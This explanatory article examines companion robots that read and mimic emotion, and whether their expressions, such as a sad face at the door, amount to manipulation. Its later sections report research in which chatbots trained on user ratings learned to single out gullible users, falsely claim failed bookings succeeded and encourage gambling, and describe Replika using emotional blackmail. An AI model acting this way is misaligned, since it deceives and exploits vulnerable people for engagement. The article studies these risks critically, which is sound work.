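# Emotion-mimicking companion robots and covert influence on users' feelings

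## How companion robots read and imitate emotion

A companion robot is a physical machine that people buy or use mainly for company, conversation or comfort. The newest models are life-sized figures with silicone skin, a moving face and a language model for conversation. Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from their face, voice, words or body signals. Emotion mimicry means producing the outward signs of an emotion through face, voice, posture or word choice, whether or not the machine feels anything.

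Suppose an owner gets up to leave the house, the robot frowns, and the owner stays another ten minutes. The owner does not know why the robot frowned. The manufacturer's engineers may not know either, because a trained network selected the expression without a hand-written rule. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, but definitions differ on whether it must also be hidden or intended. Emotional contagion is a narrower term for a person's mood shifting towards one that someone or something else displays. Emotional dependence is reliance on the robot for comfort that the user finds hard to give up, or that displaces other people. Experimenters often report the strength of such effects as an effect size, written d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the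 spread of individual scores; 0.2 usually counts as small. Laboratory experiments can test whether robots' expressions change people's feelings.

### From the camera to the motors

Companion robots get most of their input from a camera and a microphone, and some also sense touch. The UWORLD U1, a life-sized companion that the Chinese robot maker UBTECH launched in June 2026, has an electronic skin that registers where and how hard someone presses, according to Cheng in *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*. Sensors of this kind have fixed designs and do not learn, though the software that processes their signals may well do so. UBTECH says that the U1 needs no wake word and can decide for itself when to step in, but does not specify in its launch material whether a written rule or a trained model makes that decision.

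To build emotion recognition, engineers typically choose a list of emotions by hand, label each recording of a face or voice with one of them, and train a network to reproduce the labels. The network learns, for example, to link a raised eyebrow with the word "surprised". *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the U1's software uses facial expression, tone of voice and speaking patterns, and adjusts the conversation when a user seems stressed or unhappy. Other systems place a mood on continuous scales instead of choosing from a list: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and sometimes dominance (controlled to in control).

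A large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, then composes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually write a description of the character it should play, set limits on topics, and specify the format in which it receives notes from memory, but the wording of any particular reply comes from the training. Long-term memory matters when the owner gets up to leave, because the text given to the model may include what happened on previous evenings.

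Designers have tried several ways to turn a reply into a facial expression. Kismet, an early robot with movable eyes, eyebrows, ears and lips, blended postures within a space of arousal, valence and stance that its designer defined by hand. Many current systems ask a language model to attach one label, such as "happy", to a finished reply, and then play a stored pose for that label. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead controlled a robot's face using the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which the model computes each next token.

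Their method shows how scripted and learned parts mix. From a published lexicon in which people had rated English words, Liu and colleagues took the 50 most pleasant and the 50 most unpleasant words that the model stores as single tokens. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v inside the model that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. For every token, the software takes the current hidden state h, scales it to length one, and computes

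z = s(v · h) + b

where s and b are calibration constants and the software cuts off any value beyond −1 or 1. The same procedure gives a value for arousal. The two values together mark a point on a plane, and the software blends seven basic expressions according to how close the point lies to each. People had posed those seven expressions on the robot beforehand, motor by motor. So the language model's learned numbers settle how much sadness enters the blend, and an engineer settled what sadness looks like.

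Across twenty recorded replies, the face moved in the commanded direction in 87.5% of the shifts in valence, compared with 50% expected by chance. It first moved after 0.96 seconds, while systems that waited for a label took about ten seconds or longer on the same hardware. Twenty viewers of silent videos preferred the result to a static face and to a scrambled sequence in 83.5% of trials. These are small tests with one small language model, but they establish that the technique works on a physical face. Such a robot could look sad when its owner leaves even if nobody designed a sad face for departures, because its face would follow any wistful goodbye the model composed. Liu and colleagues note that showing the signal straight away can be socially inappropriate. They plan an optional stage to soften, delay or suppress it, which would let whoever configures it choose which emotions the owner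 sees.

The motors come last. The robot head in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (2026) has 29 independent movements, or degrees of freedom, 14 of them for the mouth. Its actuators pull on anchor points on the inside of the silicone skin, roughly as muscles pull on a human face. Its lip movements draw on a prepared library of mouth shapes, but engineers at Columbia University have replaced much of that preparation with learning.

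### Faces that learn from their own image

Robots were copying human expressions well before the current wave. *Facial emotion expressions in human-robot interaction* (2021), a survey, describes Leonardo, a robot whose neural network mapped a person's expression directly onto its own joints. Horii and colleagues instead had a robot estimate the person's emotion first and then generate an expression to match. The survey also describes a model that generated new expressions for mixed moods, such as anger with sadness.

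Emo, a robot from Columbia's Creative Machines Lab, adds timing to imitation. *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?* (Evarts, 2024) describes a silicone-covered head with 26 actuators, a camera in each pupil and two trained networks. One network controls the robot's own face. To train it, the researchers put Emo in front of a camera and let it move its motors at random for a few hours while software recorded which command produced which expression. From those pairs, the network learned to find the motor commands for a target expression. The lab calls this a self-model and compares it to a person practising in front of a mirror. The other network learned from videos of human faces, frame by frame, to forecast an expression from the tiny changes that precede it.

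Together the two let Emo smile along with a person. Most humanoids smile back late because they imitate a face in real time, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile*. The Columbia engineers argue that a late copy looks insincere. In *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), they report that the robot can predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before it appears, which gives the motors time to start. They also write that smiling in time requires a correct inference of the person's emotional state, but the demonstration doesn't show this. Emo predicts a facial movement, and people smile out of politeness, embarrassment and habit as well as pleasure, so a robot could match their smiles without any information about the feelings behind them.

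The same group turned to speech in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Robots commonly open and close the jaw according to the loudness of the voice, or play a stored mouth shape for each sound. The group built a mouth with ten degrees of freedom and trained it without hand-labelled examples. The robot again began by making random movements in front of a camera. Existing software then generated a synthetic video of the robot's face speaking a given sentence. A compression network reduced every real and synthetic frame to 16 numbers, which the researchers used to find the real frame closest to each synthetic one and reuse its motor command. Another network learned to turn these matches into smooth motion, using the most recent commands and the upcoming frames.

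The learned motion had a measured error of 0.012 to 0.014 on three test sentences, compared with 0.63 to 0.83 for the jaw that follows loudness. Motor commands picked at random from the training data also had a lower error than the jaw. The error is the distance from the lab's own synthetic video, so it does not measure how human the mouth looks. A survey of viewers is better evidence of that, and the learned motion received 62.5% of their preferences when compared with two simpler methods. A system trained mostly on English audio performed about as well in ten other languages.

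Early in development, nothing in a network like this favors one movement over another. People determine which movements it comes to favor by choosing a training objective, a formula that scores the network's output, and training adjusts the network to improve the score. The objective published by Hu and colleagues at Columbia rewards staying close to the target motor positions and adds a penalty when the lips fail to close on sounds such as "b", "p" and "m". It includes no measures of the listener's feelings or of how long the listener stays. Another developer could train the same kind of face on a formula that includes them. Hu and colleagues warn in the same paper that robots with this ability could win the trust of unsuspecting users, especially children and the elderly.

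### Two products of 2026

The UWORLD U1, which comes in male and female versions, is the most prominent companion robot to reach the market so far. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils 'robot companion,' sparking debate* (2026) gives prices of 119,800 yuan for the half-torso Lite, 169,800 for the Pro, and 880,000 or 990,000 for the Ultra, depending on the version. Only adults may buy or operate one, yet UBTECH's launch release (2026) lists children growing up apart from one or both parents among the groups that a donation programme is meant to support. The company planned to donate 100 units in 2026, with faces and voices that recreate particular people.

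UBTECH counted 13,361 orders by launch day, but that figure doesn't show how many people live with the robot. GeekWeek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie*, a Polish article that relays the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reports that buyers put down a refundable deposit of a few thousand yuan and that the company has not disclosed how many went on to pay in full. Deliveries began in September, and the company's founder has since conceded that they may reach only 1,500 to 2,000 units this year, according to The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities*. The first customers were businesses, including two car dealership groups and a robot park in South Korea. The Standard also describes lifelike robots of this type as stiff in expression and slow to react, and adds that China's July 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover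 them. Few homes have one of these machines and their current faces are not very good, which is relevant to concerns about their emotional pull.

UBTECH describes a fast system that responds within 500 milliseconds and a slow one for reasoning, which has hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A memory system records changes in the user's condition over the life of the product. The company says the face can form more than 300 composite micro-expressions in four categories. This sounds like a library of prepared movements, but UBTECH does not say how the software chooses among them. UBTECH stresses that the robot processes data locally where it can, and The Free Press Journal reports that the emotion model runs on a small processor inside the machine. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters is far too large for such a processor, so the slow system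 very probably runs on remote servers. The robot would then have to send some of what the owner says outside the home.

The Yansyn-X2, from Yanxi Technology of Ningbo, became known for crying. In footage from a 2026 conference in Shanghai, a demonstrator asks the robot whether it can shed tears, and a few seconds later a tear runs down its cheek. Engadget's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* relays the company's account of the three layers behind this. An algorithm analyses the conversation's context and tone to decide whether an emotional response is appropriate. If it detects sad or empathetic language, it signals components under the silicone to pull the face into a sad expression. A separate microfluidic system, a set of very fine channels for liquid, releases the tear at the corner of the eye.

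The lower two layers are plumbing and mechanics that any engineer could explain. The difficult layer is the top one, where software determines when the robot should cry. The footage does not test that layer, because the demonstrator asked for the tear. A robot that cried unprompted at the right point in a hard conversation would be a much stronger and more troubling demonstration.

### How much a face gives away

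UBTECH claims that the U1's model recognises more than 20 fine-grained emotional states with an accuracy above 90%. In its release, the company does not name a test, a set of faces or voices, or a standard for judging whether the model identified an emotion correctly.

It is hard to decide what counts as a correct reading of emotion. A developer can score a system against actors who were told to look sad, observers who judged that a face looked sad, or people's own reports that they felt sad. A system could score above 90% on actors and still do badly in a living room, where people do not perform their moods for the camera. Facial displays also follow social rules. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a review from communication studies, reports a common belief that the expressions of basic emotions are universal, but adds that people learn early to modify what they show. Western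 cultures often expect women to smile and to withhold anger, and shop assistants stay friendly while customers complain. The review also treats expressions as tools for building relationships, which means that many of them are not meant to show what a person feels. The U1 also uses tone of voice and choice of words, which may help, but UBTECH publishes no separate figures for them.

Even a system that really was 90% accurate would make many mistakes. As a simplified example, imagine a detector that only judges whether someone is sad, and is right 90% of the time whether or not they are. If its owner is sad in 5 of every 100 moments, the detector will on average catch 4.5 of them and raise false alarms in 9.5 of the other 95. About two out of three "sad" readings would then be wrong, and the robot would be comforting someone who was just tired or distracted.

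People also misread robots' emotional expressions. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people short clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a moving head and antennae but no facial expressions. Viewers picked the intended emotion 30.5% of the time. They recognised anger in 82% of cases and sadness in 55%, but love in only 1% and disgust in none. More human-like faces are easier to read. Viewers of the robot built by Liu and colleagues named the expression correctly in 85.5% of cases, though they chose from only seven options, compared with twenty in the Reachy Mini study. They still tended to confuse fear with surprise and sadness with disgust. A maker therefore cannot assume that owners will see the emotion its designers intended. An expression might affect someone's feelings in a way the company did not plan, and the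 company would not find out by checking its own emotion labels for the robot's expressions.

### Why nobody can say why the face fell

The robot's sad face at the door could have several causes. A programmer may have written a rule that plays a sad pose when the owner heads for the exit. The language model may have written a wistful goodbye, and the face changed to match it. The robot may have mirrored the owner, who looked glum about going out. Or the company may have trained the system on how long people stay, and sad faces at the door kept them longer. The owner sees the same expression in every case. The causes are hard to tell apart because of opacity, a term that covers three separate problems.

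The model is opaque, meaning that it is a learned model whose outputs nobody can trace to reasons a person can follow. Researchers are trying to solve this with interpretability, methods that read a model's internal states directly. They hope to achieve explainability, the ability to give a true and understandable reason for a particular output. The Emo-H2A readout is a modest example. An engineer could log the valence at every token and find that the face fell on the word "goodbye", but the log would not explain why the model gave the word such a low valence. Openness alone does not solve the problem either. The Columbia group has published Emo's data and networks as *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression*, so outsiders can rerun and test the system, but the files are still a mass of numbers that don't explain its outputs.

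Engagement optimisation is training or tuning a system to increase engagement, meaning measured use such as minutes, messages, clicks or returns. A robot's maker knows whether it does this but may not disclose it. The Columbia engineers published their training objective. UBTECH describes its model as "emotion-aware" and built for long-term companionship, but did not state in its launch release what the training rewarded. The company could fix this without any scientific advance by publishing a few paragraphs about the training and giving outsiders some way to check them.

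The last problem is that users cannot see what the robot has inferred about them. Cheng reports that UBTECH says owners can view, export and delete their data at any time. This promise is much more useful if "data" includes inferences, such as a stored note that the owner seemed lonely on four evenings last week, than if it covers only recordings and chat history. It is unclear from the launch coverage which is meant. Disclosing that the robot is a machine or that it reads emotions would not solve this problem, because an owner can know that the robot reads moods without knowing what it inferred on a given day or what it did with the result.

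## When influence on feelings becomes manipulation, and how a robot could learn it

Whether the robot's sad face at the door counts as manipulation depends on the definition used and on where the face came from. Four versions of the robot help compare the definitions. In the written version, a programmer wrote a rule that produces the face to make people stay. In the learned version, training that rewarded minutes of use produced the face without anyone programming it. In the borrowed version, the language model picked up wistful goodbyes from human writing, with no reward for minutes of use. The disclosed version is the learned one plus a plain notice to the owner: "We tune this robot's expressions to make you stay longer."

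### Four accounts of manipulation

In the most influential account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, describe it as the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power. Their article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective the user cannot see.

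The written version meets the definition because the owner sees the face but not the purpose behind it, and the rule works best on people who dread an empty evening. The learned version hides the same purpose, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a wording from work by Susser and co-authors that also requires the influence to be intentional, and nobody intended a sad face. The disclosed version hides nothing, so on this account it is not manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips make this hard to accept. For example, a father may tell his daughter to go out and enjoy herself while he sits at home alone. She knows exactly what he is doing but stays anyway, and the robot's sad face at the door works in much the same way.

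According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that falls short of the standards for such states, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Guilt about leaving a robot fits if leaving hurts somebody. If the robot feels nothing, the guilt is misplaced, and a notice from the company doesn't change that. But an owner who sees the robot's face, realises that the evening was pleasant and sits down again has made no mistake, so whether the robot manipulated the owner depends on the owner's state of mind. A related definition by Kenton and colleagues, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, combines faulty mental states with bypassed deliberation and some repercussion. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition could also classify a harmless story that plays on the emotions as manipulation.

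Michael Klenk, another philosopher, drops the requirement that manipulation must be hidden. He describes it as careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever brings about a desired effect without caring whether the method gives the other person a good reason. A reward for minutes of use fits this description closely, because the formula counts how long the owner stays and ignores whether the owner had a reason to. Telling the owner about the reward doesn't change the formula. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock also dispute the harm that Susser and co-authors emphasise, arguing that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims online technology erodes autonomy needs to test the claim.

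Carroll and colleagues wrote specifically about AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They examine four possible tests but offer no single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand its behaviour as part of reasoning or planning towards an objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. The fourth test is whether the influence causes harm. The table applies all the accounts to the four versions, and treats Carroll and colleagues' tests as if a case had to pass every one.

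| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) | All four tests (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Yes | No: the company manipulates, with the robot as its tool |
| Learned | Only if the company's aim counts as intention | Only if the company's aim counts as intention | Yes | Yes, if it harms the owner and the learning counts as planning |
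| Disclosed | No | Probably, if the guilt survives the notice | Yes | No: it is not covert |
| Borrowed | No | No: nobody meant to cause the guilt | No: nobody aimed at a longer stay | No: there was no incentive |

The accounts differ most over the disclosed version. Carroll and colleagues hold that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if the person knows and does not assent. Neither word suits an owner who has read the notice, feels bad about leaving and sits down again. It isn't persuasion, because the owner never assented. Nor is it coercion, which, as they explain it, leaves someone with only one acceptable choice, because the owner is still free to leave. Klenk's account fits this case better. It is also the easiest to apply to an opaque model, because an outsider could check it by reading the training objective, without establishing what anyone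 secretly intended or what the owner felt.

Harm is the hardest test to apply. Under one proposal, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. Ten lost minutes matter very little once and more if they are lost every evening, but a lonely owner may enjoy them. Another proposal is to list the parts of a person, such as beliefs and moods, that a system should have no incentive to change. This works badly for a companion robot, because people buy one partly to change their mood. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises. It would be useless if it had no influence on what students believe.

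They suggest asking people directly, for instance, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and letting the system take the answer into account. An owner could similarly tell a robot that they want to be out of the house three evenings a week. A sad face on one of those evenings would then work against the owner's stated wish. The company may still have an interest in ignoring the answer, but a stated wish gives a clearer standard than minutes of use.

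### What kind of deception a sad face is

A wistful goodbye borrowed from old novels is not manipulation under any account in the table, but it may still deceive. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that such deception is wrong because of its harmful effects on individuals and society. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief, so on their view it doesn't matter whether a programmer, a reward or old novels produced the goodbye.

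In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people attach to such signals, and this serves some further end, either the robot's own or a third party's. He separates three forms. External state deception is about the outside world, as when a robot says it is raining on a dry evening. Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. Hidden state deception conceals one that it has, and his example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. A robot's sad goodbye could involve both superficial and hidden state deception if it showed sorrow the robot does not have and drew attention away from software that counts the minutes.

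Danaher thinks that the fake sorrow is usually not deception, a position he bases on what he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings, he argues, so even a loving partner has to go by behaviour. He thinks behaviour should also count as the best evidence for robots, and that biology should not override it. Nobody doubts the feelings of people who behave normally, he says, just because they have far less brain tissue than usual. His claim is about evidence and leaves open whether a robot feels anything. Others disagree, including Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes as saying that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Musiał (2023) attacks the position directly in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports van Wynsberghe's argument that a robot cannot truly reciprocate, so a relationship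 built on its apparent reciprocity rests on deception.

But a behaviourist can also object to the learned goodbye, because Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent. A robot might look crushed when a lonely owner leaves, stay cheerful when a sociable one does, and show nothing after a whole weekend by itself. Its sadness would then depend on how the owner is likely to respond and have little to do with being left alone. That would be inconsistent by Danaher's standard, although an owner who has seen only one robot would find it hard to notice.

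Danaher takes hidden states much more seriously, and calls it betrayal when a companion robot conceals them. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a purchase, from thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal typically involves a third party, and the company behind a companion robot can be that third party. Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wooed a woman through another man. When a robot has learned to manipulate, its facial expressions serve the company's interest in longer use.

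Danaher adds that this harm is hard to explain for anyone who considers the whole relationship fake. That seems too strong, because victims of romance fraud never had a real partner but still suffer something worse than overpaying for a purchase.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, grade machines by how much humanity they claim for themselves. Their draft, written for a workshop, has four levels:

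- Level 0: the machine looks and behaves like a machine.
- Level 1: it has humanlike features but is open about being a machine.
- Level 2: it speaks or acts as if it had its own goals, and does not correct people who believe it.
- Level 3: it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

A robot that says "I'll miss you" at the door is at Level 3. Babel and colleagues would permit this only in rare cases, such as a machine trying to talk someone out of suicide, and only with strict consent beforehand. They are less clear about whether a silent sad face is also at Level 3. They write that even a speechless machine claims humanlikeness if its movements communicate emotion, but they also describe Level 3 as an explicit claim, and a frown is less explicit than a sentence.

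A bigger gap in the framework is that it grades machines by what they claim to be and ignores what their makers want from users. Babel and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum. It could return to Level 1 by adding that it is only a robot and cannot really love things. A companion robot could give the same disclaimer every morning and still have facial expressions tuned to prolong visits. The disclaimer would be true, but it would not tell the owner about the reward used to tune those expressions.

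### If nobody believes the face

One reply to the worry about deception is that everybody knows the robot is a machine, so its sad face fools no one. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions of speaking machines and computer games with stage magic. An audience can enjoy a trick without believing that the magician has sawn anyone in half. Danaher reports a related argument by Damiano and Dumouchel that humanlike cues trigger immediate emotional reactions, which help people and robots coordinate and do not depend on false belief.

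This is a good answer to the charge that the face tricks owners into believing the robot is sad, but it doesn't answer the charge of manipulation and may even support it. If a sad face moves people who know it is fake, their knowledge doesn't protect them, and the influence bypasses their judgement. Damiano and Dumouchel find this automatic reaction reassuring, but it should add to the worries of anyone who defines manipulation as bypassing judgement.

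The comparison with magic also fails because a robot's owner may not know what its expressions are for, which matters more than whether they believe the sadness is real. Theatregoers buy a ticket for the illusion and know roughly what the magician wants from them. The owner may disbelieve the sadness completely and still think the robot's face falls because they are leaving. In the learned version, it falls because a sad face tends to make people like them stay.

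Children and some people with dementia may believe that a robot feels the emotions it displays. According to HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, an overview of research on human-robot interaction, some researchers describe even Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, as emotionally persuasive to the point of manipulation when users cannot fully recognise that it is artificial. Babel and colleagues cite work by Marchegiani, who argues that false beliefs about a chatbot's humanity can lead people to apply the wrong social norms to it, and that this can continue even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Similarly, someone who would never say that a robot has feelings may still think it rude to walk away from one.

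### How a reward could produce the sad face

Carroll and colleagues describe two main ways a system can learn manipulation that no designer wanted. The first is imitation. Novels and online conversations contain plenty of guilt-laden farewells, and a language model trained on them can reproduce the pattern. Filtering them out is difficult because manipulation can be subtle. Farewells learned this way don't favour the maker in particular. The second way is optimisation on human feedback such as approval, clicks or watch time, which pushes the system towards behaviour that increases that feedback.

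An invented example shows how a robot could learn to manipulate. Each time its owner says goodbye, the robot chooses between a neutral face and a sad one, and its reward is the number of extra minutes the owner then stays. 90% of owners stay 1.0 extra minute after a neutral face and 0.8 after a sad one, perhaps because the sad face annoys them slightly. The other 10% are lonely, and they stay 1.0 extra minute after a neutral face and 6.0 after a sad one. All owners say goodbye equally often.

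A robot that cannot read moods has to treat everyone alike. The neutral face earns an average of 1.0. The sad face earns

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 1.32

so training settles on the sad face for everybody, including the nine in ten owners who leave sooner because of it. A robot that can read moods does better by keeping the neutral face for most people and showing the sad one only to the lonely:

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 1.5

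The robot now shows the sad face in a tenth of goodbyes, always to the people it affects most. An owner who isn't lonely would never see it, and neither would a cheerful reviewer who tried the robot for an afternoon.

The size of the minority makes a difference too. If p is the lonely share, the blind robot gains from showing everyone the sad face only when

0.8(1 − p) + 6p > 1

which works out at p above about 3.8%. With only 2% of owners lonely, the sad face would average 0.90, so the blind robot would leave everyone alone. The robot that reads moods would still earn 1.10 by picking out the 2%. Emotion recognition can therefore create a problem that would not otherwise exist, and no minority is too small for it.

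The robot does not have to recognize loneliness very accurately. In the case where 10% of owners are lonely, suppose it judges loneliness correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the owner is lonely. If it shows the sad face whenever it judges an owner to be lonely, it earns about 1.43, which is still more than 1.32. The sad face then appears in 18% of goodbyes, and half of the people who see it are not lonely.

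The software in the example doesn't need a concept of guilt or loneliness. It only has to vary its expressions now and then, record what follows, and repeat whatever led to more reward with owners who had similar readings. Carroll and colleagues use causal diagrams to find incentives to influence people in advance. They draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, then look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. Here the path runs from the robot's face to the owner's feelings to the minutes. The path shows that the incentive exists, but a system may fail to act on it, for example because it has too little data.

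The robot in the example looks only one goodbye ahead. A system rewarded over months would also have an incentive to make its owner lonely, because its reward per goodbye would then rise from 1.0 to 6.0. It could gain by discouraging a trip to see friends, even if the owner left no later that evening. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate, and they make the same point about recommender systems, which rank content for engagement.

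### An experiment with simulated users

The numbers in the goodbye example assume that training will find the lonely minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar assumption with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process.

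The scenarios covered four uses: talking through a personal problem, booking a ticket, getting advice about a risky choice, and discussing politics. In the version where every user would reward bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraged habits such as gambling and drinking. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and gave her tips on hiding it.

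For the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable. Each user had a short description. Exploitable users seemed gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others seemed independent and rated it poorly. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to act harmfully towards them while treating the rest appropriately. In the goodbye example, too, a robot that could read moods learned to manipulate users when only 2% of them were lonely.

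The word "gullible" may have made exploitable users too easy to identify, so the researchers changed the clues in follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable. In one test, the descriptions differed only in favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to use it. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation developed. It often guessed wrong, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users, compared with 20% for the others. A companion robot has a camera, a microphone and months of memory, which offer better clues than these tests did about which users are exploitable.

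Williams and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to every round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, though in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, and when 2% of users were exploitable, they showed none.

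Williams and colleagues wrote the exploitable users into their simulation, so it cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them, or how strongly. They acknowledge that some of the set-up was artificial, since the booking tool always failed and users who took the risky choice always had a good experience. They did not try the method on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. They also tried training over up to ten turns of conversation, but this was too unstable to add much harm, so their evidence does not cover the months-long scheming in the goodbye example.

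Moving from text to a robot's face adds more uncertainty. A face can vary in far fewer ways than a paragraph. The time a person stays would also be a much noisier signal than a simulated rating, since someone may stay ten more minutes because it has started to rain. However, the experiments needed little data. The standard setting drew 160 starting situations per environment in each round, and a fleet of 1,500 robots would probably record more goodbyes than that in a day. The experiments show that if some users are exploitable and the reward reflects it, ordinary training can teach a model to find them, even if nobody intends it.

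Williams and colleagues cite documented cases of companies retraining chatbots on feedback from their users. Babel and colleagues report that researchers have recorded Replika, a companion app, using emotional blackmail to keep conversations going. A robot maker could also use feedback from users to train a robot's facial expressions. UBTECH does not rule this out for the U1 in its launch release.

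### Whose intention counts

When the robot learns the sad goodbye through training, the engineers can truthfully say that they never planned it. It is then unclear whether the goodbye counts as manipulation under two of the accounts in the table, because those accounts depend on intention and the engineers intended only to increase the minutes users spend with the robot.

One response is to look for intention in the machine. Carroll and colleagues present Ashton's definition, based on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The goodbye robot meets three of these conditions, because it could have kept a neutral face, it logs the minutes, and it earns more reward when they go up. Foresight is less clear. A table listing 6.0 beside "sad face, lonely owner" is a prediction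 of sorts, but few people would call it foresight, and a larger network may contain nothing as readable.

Another method, from Kenton and colleagues, avoids this problem by changing the system's environment and checking whether the system adapts. If lonely owners started to leave sooner when they saw a sad face, a robot that was still learning would stop making the expression, while one that had only copied it from novels would keep making it. The method can therefore distinguish the two robots without any claim about what either understands.

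Asking the machine to explain itself is less reliable. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. The researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If a robot said it looked sad because it cared about its owner, that explanation would be no more reliable.

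The alternative is to look at the people who built the robot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, including through its designers' aims or the product's purpose. It also suggests relying on foreseeable effects, as negligence law does, which removes the need to find an intention. Financial law has a precedent for this. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They also insist that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

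Foreseeability is the best standard for judging the learned goodbye. A company chooses the reward, decides whether the robot reads moods, and can compare how its expressions affect different groups of owners. It could not have predicted the exact face the robot would learn. But since Williams and colleagues published their results in 2024, any company that rewards a mood-reading robot for time spent with its owner has had fair warning that the training may single out its most vulnerable customers.

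## Laboratory experiments with physical robots

Training can teach a robot to look sad when a user is leaving only if some users stay longer when it does. Researchers have tested such reactions in laboratories, mostly with small humanoid robots and in sessions lasting minutes. Several used NAO, a robot that can gesture, speak and change its eye colour but cannot move its face.

Much of this work builds on the media equation, a theory by Reeves and Nass. They argued that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so a few cues such as speech are enough to trigger social habits towards a machine. According to a model that Rogel and colleagues use in their study of Reachy Mini, an emotional expression could stir a feeling in the person who sees it or let that person infer what the other party intends. Owners can question an inference more easily than a feeling, for instance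 by remembering that the robot is a machine.

### Whether a robot's mood is catching

Xu (2015), in *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots*, investigated how a robot can convey mood through gestures it would make anyway, by changing details such as how fast it moves, how often it repeats a movement and how high it holds its head. People played an imitation game in which they copied gestures modified to convey a mood. They recognised the mood although nobody had told them to look for one. In the easy version of the game, the moods they reported feeling also matched the robot's, which the researchers interpreted as emotional contagion.

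The game has a weakness as a test of contagion because players performed the gestures themselves, and moving briskly with your head up may lift your mood whoever you are copying. An owner sitting at home with a companion robot does not copy its movements. The method is still worrying for anyone concerned about hidden influence, because the robot's mood has no separate display that a user could point to.

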